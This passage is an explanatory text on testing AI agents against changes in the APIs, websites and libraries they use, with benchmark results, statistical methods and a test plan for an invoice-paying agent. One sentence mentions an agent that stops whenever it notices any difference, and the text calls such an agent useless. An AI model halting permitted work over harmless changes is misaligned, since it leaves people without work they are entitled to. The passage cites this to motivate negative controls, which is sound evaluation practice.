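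Better data on q are available for libraries. In one Java study reviewed by Chen, Bi and colleagues, 4.35% of updates to the next version broke the client program, as did 11.58% of updates straight to the latest version. At 4.35% each, three single updates would carry about the same risk as one jump to the latest version, but each would leave fewer changes to search when something broke. The most common causes were changed return types and deleted packages and classes, which a Java compiler can detect, so these figures provide little information about silent changes. In one example from the review, a new default setting in a machine-learning library raised a model's accuracy from 5% to 82% without producing an error. A similar change could reduce accuracy just as much, also without an error.

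For websites, the nearest figure is that 47% of Mind2Web tasks had expired or had outdated paths after about two years, which is about 0.026 a month for each recorded path. This rate already includes the chance of failure, so it replaces λ × q for an agent that replays stored steps. The invented example assumes only 0.01.

The invented value of 0.05 for APIs is within the published range, but that range is too wide to choose a value with confidence. A company can start with 0.05 until it has its own log of changes. It has to measure q by testing the agent, because results for ordinary code may not apply to a language model.

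### Where test changes can come from

| Source | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Known calendar events | Building test services that share a movable clock | Covers only the dates that somebody lists |
| Past versions | Getting old software to run | Leaves out versions that no longer run, and models may already know the changes |
| Changes written by rule | Writing the rules and checking the results | Reflects what the authors think of as change |
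| Later data | Waiting, then working out the correct answers | Covers one period |
| A copy of the agent on live services | Months of running | Produces few failures and can't make real payments |

**Calendar events.** Developers can list month ends, daylight-saving changes, leap days and expiry dates, then set the test machine's clock to each one. They also need simulated services that use the same date, because a real bank's server, for example, keeps the real date and may reject a login dated 2028. The test harness has to put the simulated date in the model's prompt too. A test with a simulated bank can't reveal a leap-day bug in the real bank's software.

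**Past versions.** Changelogs and package registries contain changes that real maintainers made, but old software often doesn't run. *MCPEvol-Bench* found 1,461 server projects with past versions, but only 515 remained after it removed those that could not run. Ameur and colleagues had more success by installing each release with the library versions available on its publication date. Of 657 releases, 604 responded, although they only had to list their tools, not complete tasks. Pages saved in web archives usually can't log anyone in or accept an order, so *TimeWarp* rebuilt old designs as working sites.

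A replay should start with tasks that the agent can complete on the old version, then apply the update. *MCPEvol-Bench* ran 86 tasks on 50 old server versions and found that GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower than on the current versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.1% lower. The paper treats this as confirmation that change harms agents, but the real updates went from old to current, so scores were higher after the updates. The tasks may suit the newer tools better. A replay should also use updates released after the model's training data ends, because a model that has read the new documentation has an advantage it won't have with future updates.

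Rules can produce many changes with little effort and at different strengths. Kim and colleagues, for example, first renamed an agent's tools and then merged them. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the modification in each round and rewrote the server's code, and another model tested the result. The instructions favored changes that preserved the original functions, so harmful changes may be rarer than in reality. The code of generated and real updates had an average similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.71 for successive real updates and 0.42 for random pairs. This suggests that individual edits look realistic, but it doesn't show that each kind of edit occurs as often as it does in real updates.

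Generated changes can fill gaps in the historical record. In Fan and colleagues' DriftBench, the generated changes cover eight types of drift, while the 107 real changes cover only five. If agents fail much more often on generated changes than on real ones of the same type, that would suggest the rules for generating changes are too harsh.

**Later data.** Developers can freeze the agent's design in June and test it on the invoices that arrive from July onward. This catches changes in rules and requests that nobody thought to simulate. But people have to work out how each invoice should be handled, and a test from July to September doesn't show how the agent would perform at the end of the year.

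**A live copy.** A second copy of the agent can read the real services while its harness sends payments to a test account. This is the least biased source because the copy meets real changes at their real frequency. But at 0.27 failures a month, collecting ten failures would take about three years. The copy is more useful for measuring λ, if the company logs the changes the copy meets. The company can't rely on standard software to log them. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and related tools, and none of the six whose behavior they could establish asked for new approval when a tool began to accept more kinds of input.

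### How ProEvolve generates changes

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, generate changes to a whole service instead of one tool at a time. Their system, ProEvolve, represents a service such as an online shop as a graph. Each node is a type of information, such as a user's ID or an order's ID, and each link is a relation or a tool that leads from one type to another. ProEvolve has three operations:

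- **Completion** adds a capability with all the data and tools it needs, such as paying in installments.
- **Saturation** adds a shortcut, such as one tool that returns a customer's purchase history in place of several calls.
- **Deprecation** removes or disables nodes and links, and leaves another route open where a task requires one.

It produces each new version in four steps:

1. A language model examines the graph and proposes a change.
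2. The system edits the graph, then updates the code for every tool and data type that the edit affects.
3. Tests check that the graph is consistent, that the code runs and that the change does what the proposal intended. The system discards versions that fail critical checks.
4. The system selects a connected part of the new graph and builds a task around it, including the data, the simulated user's instructions and the facts the agent must obtain.

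The score depends on those facts rather than on a fixed series of calls, so an agent can make different calls after a change without losing credit.

Li and colleagues started from a shop with 51 tools and built 50 sequences of four versions each, with 3,000 tasks in total. A smaller trial on airline booking had 20 versions and 300 tasks. The tests found no defects in the tool code of 96.0% of the shop versions and 86.7% of the airline versions. Removing the faulty versions matters because a bug in a generated tool could look like an effect of drift.

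The table gives the percentage of task stages that five models, all now superseded, completed in the shop.

| Model | Original | Capability added | Then shortcut added | Then capability removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56 | 65 | 77 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | 46 | 62 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 52 | 49 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59 | 63 | 46 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 57 | 54 | 45 |

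After the removal, GPT-5 averaged 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1 in the original shop, partly because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked.

Li and colleagues attribute the differences between columns to the changes, but ProEvolve also creates new tasks for each version, so GPT-5's 21-point gain may come partly from easier tasks. The last column reflects all three changes, not just the removal. An evaluation could isolate one change by taking the tasks that are possible both before and after it and running them on both versions. ProEvolve doesn't yet change the policies an agent must follow, or what a tool does while its interface stays the same, but the researchers plan to add both.

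### Paired runs and negative controls

A paired test gives the agent the same tasks before and after a change. Let b be the number of tasks that go from right to wrong, and c the number that go from wrong to right. If the change has no effect, each task that switches is equally likely to count toward b or c. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split between b and c at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case.

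Chattopadhyay and colleagues used this test to check their repair layer for tool calls. On DICE-300, the repair corrected 29 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. A result this one-sided would occur by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)^29, or about four in a billion.

The same method can detect damage from drift. Suppose an agent's success rate on 200 tasks falls from 80% to 76%. These two rates don't show how many tasks changed in each direction, which affects whether chance could explain the drop. If eight tasks started failing and none started passing, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 0.8%, so the change probably did harm. If 20 started failing and 12 started passing, the probability is about 20%, and ordinary variation could explain the drop.

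Negative controls measure ordinary variation directly. If 6% of previously successful tasks fail after a supplier changes its logo, and 15% fail after it changes its menu, the menu change probably accounts for about nine percentage points. Controls also expose an agent that makes no silent errors but is useless because it stops whenever it notices any difference.

A change that keeps old calls working may still be unsuitable as a control, because it can let an agent send something the old version did not allow. In the study by Ameur and colleagues, 412 of 580 backward-compatible tool changes did this. For example, a tool for running commands gained a `shell` parameter that selects the program that interprets the command. An agent might use this parameter, although an existing script never would.

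### Weighting rare and severe changes

Changes differ so much in their effects that an average depends heavily on the mix. On a scale from 1 to 10, *MCPEvol-Bench* estimated that adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points and rewriting a tool's description by 0.81, while removing unneeded parameters raised them by 0.08. An evaluation should therefore estimate a failure chance q_j for each type of change and combine them as

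q = Σ w_j q_j,

where w_j is that type's share of real changes.

With these weights, testers can oversample severe changes without distorting the total. Suppose one change in 25 alters the meaning of a value. A random sample of 170 changes would include about seven of these, too few for a useful estimate. The testers can instead include 40 and give their result a weight of 1/25. The weights should come from logs of changes, not from bug reports.

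### Scoring silent errors separately

An evaluation should report correct results, visible stops and silent errors separately, and record whether the agent had a safe way to continue. In the DICE-300 test, 22 of the 85 wrong calls after drift were valid under the schema, so the validator could not detect them. On BFCL-200, 11 of the 84 wrong calls were valid.

A combined score can hide these differences. *MCPEvol-Bench* rewards stability by subtracting the standard deviation of an agent's scores across versions from their average. An agent whose scores rise from 6 to 7 to 8 on successive versions gets 7 − 1 = 6, the same as one that scores 6 every time.

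Testers should check what the agent did rather than how it worded its call. Chattopadhyay and colleagues inspected 13 answers that their repair had apparently failed to fix and found that 11 differed from the reference only in format or phrasing, such as "regular_season" for "regular season". A test of the invoice agent should compare the payments in a test account with the correct ones.

If an agent can learn from its mistakes, its first run after a change also needs a separate score, because an average over ten runs could hide a wrong payment in the first. Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate drop in performance separately from later recovery.

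### How many trials are enough

If an agent's true failure rate is p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An agent that passed all 300 trials could still have a 1% chance of failing each time an API changes. With one change a month, it would have an 11% chance of failing at least once in a year.

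When some trials fail, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. Kraishan uses it throughout the registry study. If p̂ is the share of trials that failed, the limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 15 failures in 100 trials, the range is 9% to 23%.

Both calculations assume independent trials. Running an agent 30 times on each of ten changes does not give 300 independent trials, because an agent that handles a change once will probably handle it again. In data from Ameur and colleagues, 14.5% of the 580 compatible changes gave an agent new authority, such as the power to choose where data goes, according to a test based on argument names. Treating the changes as independent gives a range of about 12% to 18%. But most of these changes came from a few servers, and when the researchers resampled whole packages, the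 range widened to 3.5% to 25.2%. Testing new changes from new providers therefore improves the estimate more than repeating runs on old ones.

### Whether the test changes are realistic

The study that introduced SchemaShield-Lite checked its artificial changes against 11 items from the official changelogs of Notion, a note-taking service, and Stripe, a payment company. Six matched the study's edits to descriptions and schemas, three resembled its added tools, and two were larger redesigns that it did not try to imitate. The Stripe items included a renamed parameter for the timing of payouts and the replacement of Stripe's methods for previewing invoices.

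Nine out of 11 is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Even if the researchers had drawn the items at random, the Wilson interval would run from 52% to 95%. They also classified the items themselves, knowing which artificial changes they hoped to match. Unannounced changes don't appear in changelogs, so the audit could not show how many of them the test leaves out.

A stronger audit would draw a random sample from many providers and have two people classify each item without seeing the artificial changes. The two will probably disagree on some items. Two *SchemaCaps* researchers separately judged whether 176 tool arguments carried authority. They disagreed on 29, and a third researcher decided those cases. The audit should also record each type's share of the sample, since those shares supply the weights w_j.

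### A test plan for the invoice agent

The company in the example could proceed as follows:

1. **List the dependencies.** For each API, website, feed and library, the team writes down the environment contracts, such as "the feed quotes euros per dollar".
2. **Log changes.** The team saves every schema and page daily for six months. At the invented rates, it would record about nine API and website changes, enough to estimate their total rate only to within about a factor of two.
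3. **Build a test environment.** This needs a test bank account, working copies of the supplier websites, a simulated exchange-rate feed, and a clock that all of them share. The agent keeps its real skills and memories, because an experienced agent can fail where a fresh one succeeds.
4. **Prepare the changes.** The team makes two sets like the one below and keeps the second in reserve.
5. **Run the pairs.** The agent processes the same invoices five times before each change and five times after it.
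6. **Score the results.** The team checks the test account and the agent's email to the finance team, then records a correct result, a visible stop or a silent error.

| Type of change | Source | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface changes | Changelogs and rules | 40 | The bank closes `/v2/payments` |
| Changed meanings | Rules | 40 | A supplier's amounts switch from dollars to euros |
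| Website changes | Old designs and rules | 40 | The invoice list splits over two pages |
| Calendar events | Moving the clock | 50 | The agent runs on 29 February 2028 |
| Negative controls | Rules | 60 | The supplier's logo changes |

The team also tests the agent on the next quarter's invoices, because the formula leaves out changes in requests and payment rules.

Suppose the agent handles every control correctly and gives the same result in all five runs after each change. The team would then combine its test results with the rates from its log, as in the invented example below.

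| Type of change | Changes per month | Stops in the test | Silent errors in the test | Stops per month | Silent errors per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface changes | 0.9 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 0.113 | 0.023 |
| Changed meanings | 0.1 | 2 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 0.005 | 0.060 |
| Website changes | 0.5 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Calendar events | 1.0 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0 | 0.020 |
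| Total | 2.5 | | | 0.143 | 0.128 |

The total is again 0.27 failures a month, and nearly half of them are silent. Changed meanings make up 4% of the changes but cause 47% of the silent errors, so the team should address them first. For example, the harness could hold any payment whose currency or amount doesn't match the purchase order. The team would then test this fix on the reserve set, because the developers may have fitted it to the changes they had seen.

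The calendar estimate is the least certain. One failure in 50 is compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 10.5%, or 0.004 to 0.105 failures a month. Once the clock can be changed, testing more dates takes little work, so the team should add some before relying on the total.

Finally, the team runs a copy of the agent on the live services for six months. If the estimate of 0.27 is right and the team has not applied any fixes, the copy should fail once or twice. The chance of five or more failures would be only about 2.5%, so that many would suggest that the test is missing a kind of change or that the logged rates are too low. The team should repeat the paired runs whenever it replaces the model or the harness, because either can alter the chance that a change causes a failure.
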